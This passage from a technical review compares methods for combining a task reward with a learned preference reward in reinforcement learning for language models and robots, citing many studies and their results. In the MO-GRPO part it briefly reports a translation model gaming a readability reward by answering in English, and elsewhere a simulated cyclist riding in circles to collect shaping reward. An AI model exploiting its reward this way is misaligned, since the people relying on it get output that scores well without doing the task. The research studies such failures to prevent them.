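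Small spreads also magnify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) derives a lower limit on the error in GRPO's updates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward, so halving the standard deviation quadruples the limit if the noise stays the same. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) reports a test on recommendation lists in which the reward was the share of respondents who had named an item. Dividing by the group's spread could give an item named by one person in 40 the same advantage as an item named by all 40. One run diverged after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally once the researchers controlled the length of the lists, so they treat the failure as a worst case.

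Without the division, the advantage in an all-correct group is λ(pᵢ − p̄). *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a Bradley–Terry-style model. The paper's explanation is that division helps when rewards are reliable and harms when they are noisy and close together. That is a good reason to avoid division for a preference reward, although the test did not include a separate task reward.

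### Normalising each reward before adding

The alternative is to normalise the task reward and the preference reward separately within each group before adding them. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with groups of two answers and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. In one group, the second answer is better on one reward, so the totals are (0, 1). In the other, it is better on both, so the totals are (0, 2). The table gives the advantage of the better answer; the other answer's advantage is the negative of that number.

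| Totals | Add, then divide by the spread | Add, no division | Normalise each reward, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| (0, 2) | 0.71 | 1 | 1.41 |

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that with only two answers in a group, dividing by the group's standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If the algorithm adds the two rewards before dividing, an answer that wins on both therefore gets no more credit than one that wins on only one.

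GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so the combined advantage is the task advantage + λ × the preference advantage. It then normalises this sum across the whole batch. Because the final divisor is computed from the answers to many prompts, λ no longer cancels when all the answers to one prompt are correct.

Separate normalisation also deals with the unknown scale of the preference reward. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the algorithm adds the rewards before normalising, the advantage follows the reward with the larger spread. For uncorrelated rewards, the correlation between each reward and the advantage is that reward's standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the sum. In the earlier example, with spreads of 0.5 for the task term and 1.5 for the preference term, the correlations are 0.32 and 0.95. If the algorithm normalises the two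 rewards separately and weights them equally, both correlations are 0.71. Preference comparisons don't determine a reward's scale or additive constant, but with separate normalisation, multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant to it leaves the ranking of answers unchanged.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English to Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Ordinary GRPO raised a Llama model's readability score from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered its accuracy score from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model avoided difficult Japanese words by answering in English, which scored 0.99 for readability. With separate normalisation, readability rose to 0.69 and accuracy to 0.66. A language model acting as judge preferred these translations to those of the untrained model 69% of the time, while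 it preferred ordinary GRPO's translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time.

Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on several tasks. When a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call software tools, separate normalisation raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%, averaged over five runs. Adding the rewards without any division left formatting at 0%, so dropping the division is not always safe. In mathematics, the second reward was for keeping answers under 4,000 tokens, and the researchers measured accuracy on AIME, a competition exam:

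| Model | Before this training | Add, then normalise | Normalise, then add |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

Separate normalisation was better for all three models, but all three still lost accuracy in exchange for shorter answers. Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers exceeded the limit, and the number clearly rose only at 0.25. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the length reward being much easier to earn than the accuracy reward. Normalising makes two rewards vary by the same amount, but one can still be easier to improve than the other.

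An independent comparison found a smaller benefit from GDPO. In *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) trained models of four sizes to write Python programs, using seven rewards. GDPO's average accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. The researchers' own method adds the original rewards and replaces GRPO's divisor with one that depends only on the correlations between those rewards. When all the answers have the same task reward, this divisor is 1, so λ does not cancel. The method beat GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points, but the engineer still has to allow for the scale of each reward when setting λ.

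Separate normalisation has its own drawback, because it erases the size of the original differences. *CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a group of eight correct answers, one of which scores 0.01 lower than the rest on a secondary reward. Before the batch-wide step, that answer gets −2.47. This is a larger penalty for a trivial flaw than wrong answers receive in another group, where four answers earn nothing on either reward and each gets −1.87. These figures assume equal weights, and in this example the wrong answers get the larger penalty once λ falls below about 0.61.

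Leng and colleagues also measured the effect in training, using GDPO on a mixture of mathematics, code, instruction following and writing. The secondary rewards were a length reward and, for writing, a score from a reward model. Compared with a run without these rewards, the model scored 7.9 points lower on mathematics and 5.3 points higher on writing. Towards the end of training, 16% of the mathematics groups contained only correct answers, so the length reward alone determined how the answers in those groups ranked.

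An engineer who deliberately chose the size of each reward may not want to equalise them. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) instead centres each reward's advantage on zero and divides all the advantages by the spread of their sum, which keeps the ratios between the rewards. This suits rewards in known units, such as metres or joules, but the ratio between a learned preference reward and the task reward means little until someone has calibrated the preference reward.

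### Adding rewards, advantages or losses

Researchers commonly train robot controllers with PPO, an algorithm that offers several places to combine rewards. *One Policy, Many Styles* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) compared three of these places on simulated humanoids. The robots had to walk at a target speed while a user set the weights of five styles: energy use, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. The researchers wrote the style rewards by hand, so the results cover how to combine rewards but not how to learn them.

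The study used two simulation frameworks. In ProtoMotions, the task reward had a fixed weight of 0.3 and the styles shared a weight of 1.0. In MimicKit, the weights were 0.1875 for the task, 0.625 for the styles and 0.1875 for a reward for moving like recorded human motion. Dividing the total style weight by the task weight gives a λ of about 3.3 in both frameworks. The user's settings only controlled how the style weight was divided among the five styles.

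PPO uses a critic network to predict future return, and calculates an action's advantage from how much better things went than predicted. Reward-level aggregation adds the rewards first and trains one critic on the sum. Advantage-level aggregation trains a separate critic for each reward and adds the advantages. Loss-level aggregation also keeps separate advantages, but applies PPO's limit on update size to each one and adds the resulting losses. With perfect critics, adding rewards and adding advantages would give the same result, so differences between those two presumably come from critic errors or other training details.

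In the table, "response" is how fast a style's score rises as its weight increases, and "leakage" is how much the other styles' scores change at the same time. Each figure is an average over three training runs.

| Framework | Where the rewards combine | Task reward | Response | Leakage | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | Rewards | 0.761 | 0.454 | 0.285 | 7.4% |
| ProtoMotions | Advantages | 0.409 | 0.232 | 0.108 | 8.0% |
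| ProtoMotions | Losses | 0.414 | 0.225 | 0.112 | 7.9% |
| MimicKit | Rewards | 0.870 | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.34% |
| MimicKit | Advantages | 0.865 | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.25% |
| MimicKit | Losses | 0.858 | 0.500 | 0.352 | 0.32% |

In ProtoMotions, adding the rewards first gave nearly twice the task reward of the other methods and twice the response, but more than twice the leakage. The researchers also tried PCGrad in ProtoMotions, which alters the updates for different rewards when they conflict, and its results were close to those of the two later methods. In MimicKit, the three methods differed little on the task, and the later ones again had less leakage. The later methods also covered a wider range of trade-offs between styles in MimicKit, whereas adding the rewards first covered the widest range in ProtoMotions. The frameworks define a fall differently, so their fall rates are not comparable.

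A smaller test in a driving simulator only partly repeated the pattern. Adding advantages gave the strongest response but the most leakage, while adding losses gave the least of both. Huang and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere. An engineer who switches methods therefore cannot assume that the same λ will produce the same behaviour, even if the rewards and their scales stay the same.

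## Weights that change during training

The weight λ can change during training. If it starts high and falls to zero, human preferences guide the agent early on, when it has learned little, and the task reward alone determines what it finally learns. If it starts low and rises, the agent learns the task first and the preferences afterwards. DeepSeek followed the same order when it trained its R1 language model.

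In the earlier table of four policies, lowering λ changes which policy is best. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the engineer multiplies it by 0.98 after every episode. After 21 episodes, λ is below 2/3, and the best policy changes from C, which waits for people, to B. After 69 episodes, λ is below 0.25, and the best policy is A, which takes the shortest route regardless of who is in the way. This schedule is therefore bad for an engineer who wants a considerate robot, though it works well if the engineer only wants people's help in teaching the task.

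### Human feedback that fades

TAMER+RL, the 2010 method mentioned earlier, grew out of a simpler one called TAMER. In TAMER, a model learns a prediction, H(s, a), of how much a human trainer will approve or disapprove of action a in state s. The agent ignores the task reward and takes the action with the highest H. It learns quickly, but agents trained on the task reward often overtake it later. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the quality of the two signals. Human feedback carries a lot of information about each action, but trainers make mistakes and get bored. The task reward provides little information at most steps but is correct by definition.

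They tested eight ways of combining the two on mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth between two hills until it can climb one. The task reward is −1 per step, so a return of −100 means about 100 steps. They used two human models from training sessions with 19 people, one typical of the group and one the best. Both models stayed fixed while the agent learned from the task reward.

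Four of the eight methods did well. The table lists them by the names Knox and Stone later used. Q(s, a) is the action value, the agent's estimate of the return it will get after taking action a in state s.

| Method | What the human model changes |
|---|---|
| Reward shaping | The agent trains on task reward + λH |
| Q augmentation | The agent uses Q + λH in place of Q, both to choose actions and to update its estimates |
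| Action biasing | The agent takes the action with the highest Q + λH but updates Q from the task reward alone |
| Control sharing | With probability λ, the agent takes the action with the highest H; otherwise it chooses for itself |

Of the four methods, only reward shaping produces a combined reward in the sense used so far. The weight λ stayed constant in Q augmentation. In the other three methods, including reward shaping, it shrank by 2% after each episode, leaving 13% of its starting value after 100 episodes and almost nothing after 500.

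Action biasing earned the most reward over 500 episodes with both human models, followed by control sharing. The advice also had a lasting effect. After 1,000 episodes, an agent trained on the task reward alone averaged about −99 or −103 per episode, depending on its starting estimates. Almost all the combinations that beat it after 500 episodes also beat its 1,000-episode average. All the agents had the same objective by the end of training, so the difference came from what they had tried earlier.

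Knox and Stone noticed that three of the four successful methods had a fading weight and that none of the four unsuccessful ones did. Fading the weight may therefore help, but the eight methods also differed in what they changed, and no experiment compared a fading weight with a constant one in the same method.

If every action value starts at 0 in a task where all returns are negative, each attempt at an action lowers its estimate. The agent first tries the actions that the human model recommends, so their estimates soon fall below those of the actions it didn't recommend. Starting the estimates at about −120 avoided this, and nearly every combination then did better.

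### Steering actions without changing the reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2012) reports a second test, which added a task called cart pole. In this task, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright and earns a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. Action biasing and control sharing again beat both the agent that used only the task reward and the agent that used only the human model, on total reward and on reward at the end of training. Q augmentation did too, by a smaller margin. Reward shaping made no significant difference even at the best weight tested. Action biasing and control sharing were also less sensitive to a badly chosen weight than the other methods.

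Knox and Stone concluded from these results that human feedback helps more the more directly it affects the choice of action, and less the more it enters the agent's value estimates. A fading reward could force the robot crossing the room to relearn its value estimates after every episode. If H averages 0.5 per step over a long episode and γ is 0.99, the human reward contributes up to 50 to those estimates at λ = 1. Cutting λ by 2% then lowers the correct estimate by up to 1, a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. Under action biasing, Q never contains human reward, so the agent has nothing to unlearn when λ falls.

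More than one laboratory has found this pattern. The survey *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (2020) found that methods acting on the policy generally outperformed those acting on rewards or values. But most of this evidence comes from small problems and feedback on single actions, and a preference reward fitted to comparisons of whole clips may carry different information.

Knox and Stone also let the trainer step in while the agent was already learning from the task reward. Because the trainer may return in episode 25 to correct something new, they made the weight depend on the agent's current situation instead of simply fading with time. The system describes each situation by a set of features. Each feature has a trace between 0 and 1 that rises when the trainer gives feedback while the feature is active and decays otherwise. The weight is the average trace of the active features,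 weighted by their activation and multiplied by a constant. For example, if two features have traces of 0.9 and 0.1 and the current situation activates them at 0.8 and 0.2, the average is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With the activations reversed, it is 0.26. The human model therefore has most influence in situations like those the trainer has just judged.

In this version, every combination outscored the agent that had only the task reward on both tasks. On cart pole, even the weakest combination earned nearly twice as much as that agent. But each condition had only three runs, because a person had to train the agent for 8 to 15 minutes in every run. The trainer was one of the researchers.

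### Rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

A fading weight protects the task by removing the human reward in the end. Another approach is to add a reward that cannot change which policies are best, whatever its weight. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to construct one, known as potential-based shaping. The engineer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and rewards each move from a state s to the next state s′ by the discounted change in potential:

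F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The proof rests on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Let the agent pass through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ. The discounted total of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except at the two ends, which leaves

γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, the total is −Φ(s₀). This depends only on where the agent started, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. Multiplying F by λ makes the total −λΦ(s₀), which is still the same for every policy, so there is no threshold at which a growing λ changes the best policy.

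Φ needs to be zero at the end of an episode. If it measures closeness to the goal and keeps its value when time runs out, the robot receives some reward for stopping near the goal without reaching it.

Basing the added reward on a potential would have removed the incentive for the simulated cyclist described earlier to ride in circles. With no discounting and a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal, riding a metre away from the goal loses the reward gained by riding a metre towards it, so a full circle gives no net reward. Ng and his co-authors traced several failures of this kind to rewards that do not come from a potential, and gave methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

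*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further knowledge of the environment, an engineer cannot rule out that any other kind of added reward will make a worse policy the best one. Such a reward does not always do so. In the table of four policies, A stays best at λ = 0.1 even though the preference reward there is not derived from a potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the 1999 theorem by characterising all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies in a particular task.

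### What full protection costs

A preference reward added as it stands is not potential-based. The four policies in the earlier table all start in the same place, so a potential-based reward would give them all the same return, but their preference returns differ. The engineer adds the preference reward because it distinguishes between ways of crossing the room by giving them different returns, which a potential-based reward cannot do.

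If a method guarantees that the best task policies will stay best, people's preferences can only help the agent find such a policy sooner or decide between policies that tie on the task. Potential-based shaping directly does only the first, because it adds the same amount to tied policies, though it may affect which of them training finds. Neither use would make the robot give up one unit of task return for four units of consideration. That restriction is a safeguard if the task reward is authoritative, but a drawback if it is only rough.

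It can also be hard to get a useful potential from human feedback. Of the eight methods in the 2010 mountain car test, the one that set Φ(s) to the highest human reward available in state s had the least effect. A potential needs information about which states are better to be in, and Knox and Stone suspect that trainers' signals contain little of this, though they do indicate which action is better in a given state. Asking people for this information directly may work better. Bahrpeyma describes a method in which users name intermediate states that the agent should pass through, which is easier for them than assigning potentials. Their answers can be converted directly into a potential.

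A method from 2015, dynamic potential-based advice, seemed to offer a way round this. It learns a potential from any advice reward at all, while the agent is training. To see the difficulty, suppose the potential is over states and actions and the learning has settled, so that

Φ(s, a) = −advice(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′)

Rearranging gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice(s, a). The left side is the shaping reward, so the agent receives the advice itself, as if the engineer had added it directly. The method's developers had claimed that the best policy would not change if the potential started at zero. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof and confirmed in experiments that bad advice could leave the agent with an inferior policy. The fault had not shown in the original tests because they used only good advice,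 such as a reward for moving right or down in a grid with its goal in the bottom right corner.

Behboudian and colleagues derived a correction that restored the guarantee, but with this correction, good advice no longer sped up learning. They recommend an alternative, similar to action biasing, that doesn't change the reward. It biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice at the start and then reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, this sped up learning when the advice was good, and the agent still reached the best policy when the advice was misleading.

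*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based rewards with ordinary shaping rewards on a humanoid robot. The potential-based rewards made learning only slightly faster, but they were much less sensitive to changes in scale. This could matter more than the small gain in speed when a learned reward has an arbitrary unit.

### A task reward that fades

When the task reward is only rough, an engineer may want to fade that instead. Liu and Chen (2022), in *Task Decoupling in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning for Personalized Human-Robot Interaction*, train on

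μ × task reward + preference reward

and lower μ during training. They argue that a hand-written reward can get the robot started but would distort its final behaviour if it kept a large weight. Dividing the sum by μ shows that λ = 1/μ, so a falling μ is a rising preference weight.

Their linear schedule lowers μ from μ₀ to zero over the course of training. With μ₀ = 15, λ starts at 0.07 and reaches 0.13 halfway through training and 0.67 with a tenth left. It then grows without limit, and at the end only the preference reward counts. Their exponential schedule multiplies μ by 1 − ρ at each step. μ halves about every 69,000 steps with ρ = 0.00001 and about every 693,000 steps with ρ = 0.000001.

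In the simulated test task, a robot arm had to bring a spoonful of food to a person's mouth without spilling it, moving too fast or pressing on the person. The hand-written task reward was minus the distance from spoon to mouth. The other requirements had to be learned from comparisons of whole attempts. A script supplied 50,000 comparisons per training run.

Liu and Chen added the fading task reward to two existing algorithms, PEBBLE and PrefPPO, a version of PPO that trains on a preference reward. They set μ₀ to 1 for PrefPPO and 15 for PEBBLE. In learning curves averaged over three runs, both combinations came close to agents trained on the true reward and clearly beat the same algorithms without the distance reward. The distance reward by itself was nearly useless. The combinations also did well when 10% of the script's answers were wrong, when its answers were noisy, or when it gave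 more weight to the end of an attempt than to the beginning.

The choice of schedule affected the results. Liu and Chen tried linear schedules with μ₀ at 1, 5 and 10 for PrefPPO and at 10, 15 and 20 for PEBBLE, and exponential schedules starting at 5, 10 and 30 for both. They recommend the linear schedule or the slower exponential one, because these keep the task reward active for a long time. If ρ applies to each environment step, the faster exponential schedule leaves almost none of the task reward after a million steps, in runs of 8 or 16 million. They still had to tune μ₀ carefully, so using a schedule means choosing a starting value and a rate instead of one number.

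These results may not carry over to comparisons that ignore the task. The script preferred whichever attempt had the higher true reward, which included getting the food into the person's mouth, so the learned reward could replace the distance reward when it disappeared. Ding and colleagues' raters judged only how human-like the simulated hands looked, so fading the task reward there would leave natural movement as the only objective. Similarly, a feeding robot trained only on comparisons of comfort might learn to hold the spoon still, since that would avoid spilling food or pressing on the person.

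An engineer who plans to fade the task reward should therefore ask people which attempt was better overall rather than which was more pleasant. This requires many comparisons. At the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, 50,000 would take 42 to 71 hours, and whole attempts at feeding someone take longer to watch than the short clips those contractors compared.

### Learning a correction to the task reward

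A schedule changes the weight everywhere at once, although a rough task reward may be right in some situations and wrong in others. The residual reward models introduced earlier deal with this by fitting the sum of the two rewards to people's choices:

combined reward = prior reward + residual(state, action, prior reward)

The prior reward is the one the engineer has before collecting any human comparisons, and it stays fixed. The residual is a neural network that learns only to correct the prior's errors, so it has little to correct where the prior already ranks clips as people do. In effect, the comparisons set the prior's influence separately for each situation.

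Cao and colleagues tested this mainly on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as pressing a button or unlocking a door. The script gave 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps, and they ran each method ten times. They tried three kinds of prior: a distance reward written by hand, a reward function written by GPT-5, and a reward learned from demonstrations. All three beat PEBBLE, which started without a prior. GPT-5's reward did best when the robot received exact positions, and the reward from demonstrations was slightly worse. The researchers also trained agents on the prior alone in two tasks. Success never exceeded 60% in either task, but adding the residual raised it to 100%.

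Keeping the prior separate appears to matter. When the researchers trained a single network on demonstrations and then adjusted it with comparisons, success on the button task stalled at 20%. When they kept the same demonstration reward as a fixed prior and added a residual to it, success reached 100%. The prior also helped when the scripted answers were unreliable. The table shows final success on the button task with noisy answers and with a fixed share of wrong answers.

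| Method | Noisy answers | 10% wrong | 15% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | 71.8% | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| With hand-written prior | 98.5% | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| With GPT-5 prior | 94.9% | 91.3% | 48.7% |
| With demonstration prior | 86.6% | 46.5% | 28.8% |

The noisy column uses PEBBLE as the underlying algorithm and the other two columns use a different one, so figures can be compared only within a column. With 15% of answers wrong, the robot failed more than half the time even with the best priors.

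Poor priors did little harm. A prior that covered only the distance from gripper to object, with nothing about the goal, still led to full success. A prior of zero started more slowly than PEBBLE because the researchers had removed the free exploration that PEBBLE normally begins with. The reversed prior mentioned earlier worked because the residual network receives the prior's value as an input. The network could learn that low values go with preferred behaviour and apply an opposite correction larger than the prior.

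GPT-5's prior for a simulated walking robot had a subtler fault. The true reward multiplies a posture score by a speed score, so a robot that has fallen over earns nothing however fast it slides. GPT-5 identified the right quantities but added them, so a robot could earn half the maximum just by standing upright. The walking agents learned more slowly with this prior than with a simpler one that only penalised leaning over.

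Although the method has no λ to tune, the relative scale of the prior and the residual still matters. The residual ranges from −1 to 1, and turning a prior value r into −r takes a residual of −2r, so this is possible only if r lies between −0.5 and 0.5. According to the paper, comparisons could not correct a prior with a much larger spread, and the residual would outweigh a prior with a much smaller one. The main text scales the prior by subtracting a running mean and dividing by the standard deviation, but the appendix only divides, and only if the standard deviation exceeds 1.

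The advantage held on a physical arm. After 600,000 steps of training in simulation, policies with a prior succeeded in 85% of real attempts at picking up a block and moving it to a target, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. On pushing a block, they succeeded in 70% of attempts and PEBBLE's in 50%, but the gap narrowed to 95% against 90% after 800,000 steps. These results show that a residual can correct a rough task reward. Because all the comparisons used to train the policies came from the true task reward, the results do not test whether a residual can add preferences about how the task is done to a task reward that is already right.

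### Learning the weight from task return

A second, outer learning process can also choose λ. The inner process trains the agent on the combined reward at the current λ. The outer process then measures the resulting task return and adjusts λ to increase that return.

Suppose the policy has adjustable parameters θ, and write T(θ) and P(θ) for its task and preference returns. One inner update of size α moves the parameters in the direction that raises the combined return:

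θ′ = θ + α(∇T(θ) + λ∇P(θ))

Here ∇T lists how fast the task return rises with each parameter, and ∇P does the same for the preference return. The effect of λ on the task return after this update is

dT(θ′)/dλ = α ∇T(θ′) · ∇P(θ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If the sum is positive, the change that pleases people also helps the task, and the outer process raises λ. For example, the two parameters might control the robot's speed and its distance from people. Early in training, the gradients might be (3, −1) for the task and (1, 2) for the preferences, which gives 3 − 2 = 1, so λ rises. Later, when the robot is already fast, the task gradient might have shrunk to (0.5, −1). With the same preference gradient, the sum is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so λ falls.

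This sort of outer loop uses the preference reward to help the agent learn the task. If it compares fully trained agents and λ = 0 is among the options, the weight it picks does at least as well on the task as using no preference reward, apart from measurement error. But when training always finds the best policy, task return never rises with λ, so an outer loop that measures only task return will not make the agent more considerate of pedestrians. To achieve that, the engineer has to include human approval in what the outer loop measures.

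The version that optimizes λ for only the next update has a weaker guarantee, and may discard advice that would help only after many updates. It also fails when the robot has never reached its goal, which is when help is most needed. The measured task return is then the same whatever the robot does, so the estimated ∇T is zero and λ does not change.

Bahrpeyma describes a related method that learns the whole extra reward, not just its weight. It ranks the agent's recorded attempts by their task return, fits a reward for every step to those rankings, and alternates between updating this reward and updating the policy. The fitting is similar to learning a preference reward from people, except that the rankings come from the task reward. The method therefore needs no human answers, but it also cannot learn how people want the agent to behave while it does the task.

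### Why stored experience needs new labels

Many robot-learning algorithms, including PEBBLE, store past steps and train on them repeatedly. Each entry records the state, the action, the next state and the reward. Suppose a step earned a task reward of 0 and a preference reward of 0.6 when λ was 1, so its stored reward is 0.6. Once λ has fallen to 0.25, the same step is worth 0.15. If the robot repeats the step, the store will contain two entries for the same behaviour, with rewards of 0.6 and 0.15, and the agent will learn a value between them that matches neither weight. Stored rewards also become outdated when λ stays fixed but the reward model changes after new comparisons, or when running statistics rescale its output.

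The remedy is to store the parts of the reward separately and combine them only when needed. Liu and Chen store the task reward with each step, and calculate the preference reward and the current weight when the algorithm draws that step for training. Cao and colleagues relabel all stored steps after every update of the reward model, and keep the prior's original value alongside so that relabeling does not change it. This takes some computation but requires no new experience or human answers.

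PPO discards its experience after each round of updates, so it has little to relabel when λ changes. But its critic has learned to predict returns under the old λ and needs time to adjust. The same is true of any algorithm that learns value estimates from the combined reward, which is a reason to change λ gradually. Under action biasing, the stored experience and the value estimates contain only the task reward, so the engineer can change λ at any time without relabelling anything.

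## Rules that let the task reward decide first

Under a weighted sum, a large enough preference reward can make up for failing at the task. A gate prevents this by using the preference reward only to rank behaviours with the same task result. If two of a robot's four trips reach the goal, both score higher than the two failures, even if the failures were more pleasant for the people in the room. The preference reward is used only to order the two successes and to order the two failures.

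A gate needs a task result with few possible values. Discounting breaks most ties between trips, so if the engineer gated on the discounted return, people's preferences would rarely affect the outcome. The engineer can instead gate on whether the robot arrived. Language-model tasks often have such a result because a verifier, a program that checks an answer, returns 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

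### The Qwen2.5-Math reward

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, give the reward that Alibaba used to train a family of mathematics models:

r = σ(0.5 × r_m) + (r_v − 1)

Here r_v is the verifier's 0 or 1, and r_m is the reward model's output, which can be any number. The logistic function σ maps half of r_m to a value between 0 and 1. The second term is 0 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so correct answers total between 0 and 1 and wrong answers between −1 and 0. Even a correct answer with a low reward-model score (r_m = −4, total 0.12) outranks a wrong one with a high score (r_m = 4, total −0.12).

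This is still a weighted sum, with λ = 1 and σ(0.5 × r_m) as the preference reward. A right answer always scores higher than a wrong one because the verifier's reward differs by 1 between them, while the preference reward differs by less than 1. For any task reward that is either 0 or 1, right answers stay ahead as long as λ times the range of the preference reward is less than 1.

Training can make a correct answer less likely even when its reward is higher than that of every wrong answer. Suppose a group contains two correct answers with r_m = 4, one correct answer with r_m = −4 and one wrong answer with r_m = 4. Their rewards are 0.88, 0.88, 0.12 and −0.12, with a mean of 0.44. Yang and colleagues train with GRPO and divide by the group's standard deviation, which gives advantages of 0.85, 0.85, −0.62 and −1.08. The third answer is correct, but its advantage is negative because its reward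 is below the mean, so training makes it less likely.

The choice of problems also affects how often the reward model alone decides, which happens when a group's answers are all correct or all wrong. Yang and colleagues sampled eight answers to each problem, kept only the 66,000 problems with two to five correct answers, and then trained on 32 answers per problem. A model that is right a quarter of the time gets all 32 wrong in only about one group in 10,000, compared with one in ten for groups of eight. Groups that the reward model alone decides are therefore rare at first, though all-correct groups become more common as the model improves.

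The team labelled answers by whether the final result was right, not by human opinion, and trained the reward model on those labels with a ranking loss. The formula would work unchanged with a reward fitted to people's choices, but the finished models' accuracy does not measure human approval. That accuracy also reflects new training data, so it does not isolate the gate's contribution.

### How HERO divides the scores

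A method from Meta called HERO allows a more direct test. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, split the answers to each problem into those the verifier accepts and those it rejects, then rescale the reward model's scores separately in each set. If m is an answer's position between the lowest score in its set (0) and the highest (1), the rewards are

rejected answers: −α + 2α × m

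accepted answers: (1 − β) + 2β × m

With α = β = 0.05, rejected answers receive between −0.05 and 0.05 and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The best rejected answer gets α and the worst accepted one gets 1 − β, so the order holds when α < 1 − β, or

α + β < 1

The method allows each range to be as large as 1, so an engineer has to check this condition. If both ranges are 0.6, a rejected answer could score higher (0.6) than an accepted one (0.4).

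Small ranges also avoid the problem in the Qwen example. With eight answers per problem and ranges of 0.05, an accepted answer in a mixed group always scores above the group's mean, so its advantage is positive. But the rescaling discards the size of the original differences. If a group has only two rejected answers, with raw scores of 2.00 and 2.01, they receive −0.05 and 0.05.

HERO then multiplies all the rewards for a problem by a weight that depends on s, the standard deviation of the reward model's raw scores for that problem:

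weight = 0.5 + 1.5 / (1 + exp(−5(s − s̄)))

Here s̄ is a running average of s over problems. A problem with average spread gets a weight of 1.25, one with a spread 0.5 above average gets 1.89, and one with a spread 0.5 below gets 0.61. Tao and colleagues reason that the model can learn most from problems with widely spread scores. The appendix gives different constants, with weights from 0.4 to 3 and a steepness of 6. All answers to a problem get the same weight, so it cannot change their order.

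### What HERO gained

The main experiments used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small language model, which went through a short round of supervised training before training on 2,000 mathematics problems. Four test sets had answers that a program can check easily. For two others, GPT-4o compared the model's answer with a reference answer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Verifier only | HERO |
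|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Both kinds | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Both kinds | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO came first in every row. Its lead over the better of the two single rewards was 9.2 points in the second row and between 1.7 and 5.2 points in the others. On a weaker 8-billion-parameter model trained on the easily checked problems, the lead was about 2 points on both kinds of test. HERO's reward model, like Qwen's, was trained mostly on answers known to be right or wrong, and every figure here measures task success. The results therefore show that a gated second reward can help a model learn the task, but not whether people would like the answers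 better.

Tao and colleagues also tested an alternative, a weighted average of the two rewards. Their weight applies to the verifier, so weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 correspond to λ = 9, 1 and 0.11. In this test and the next ones, the figure for hard-to-check problems covers only one benchmark, HardVerify-Math.

| Method | Easy to check | HardVerify-Math |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, λ = 9 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
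| Weighted average, λ = 1 | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Weighted average, λ = 0.11 | 55.9 | 60.4 |
| HERO without problem weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

The gate alone therefore beat the best weighted average by about 2 and 8 points. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because the researchers do not state how they scaled the reward model's scores before averaging. Those scores can differ by several units. At λ = 0.11, a raw difference of 10 would outweigh the difference between a right and a wrong answer, so even the smallest λ may have been too large. Oddly, the average closest to verifier-only training did worse on easily checked problems than the verifier alone, which scored 58.3. Some of these differences are probably noise.

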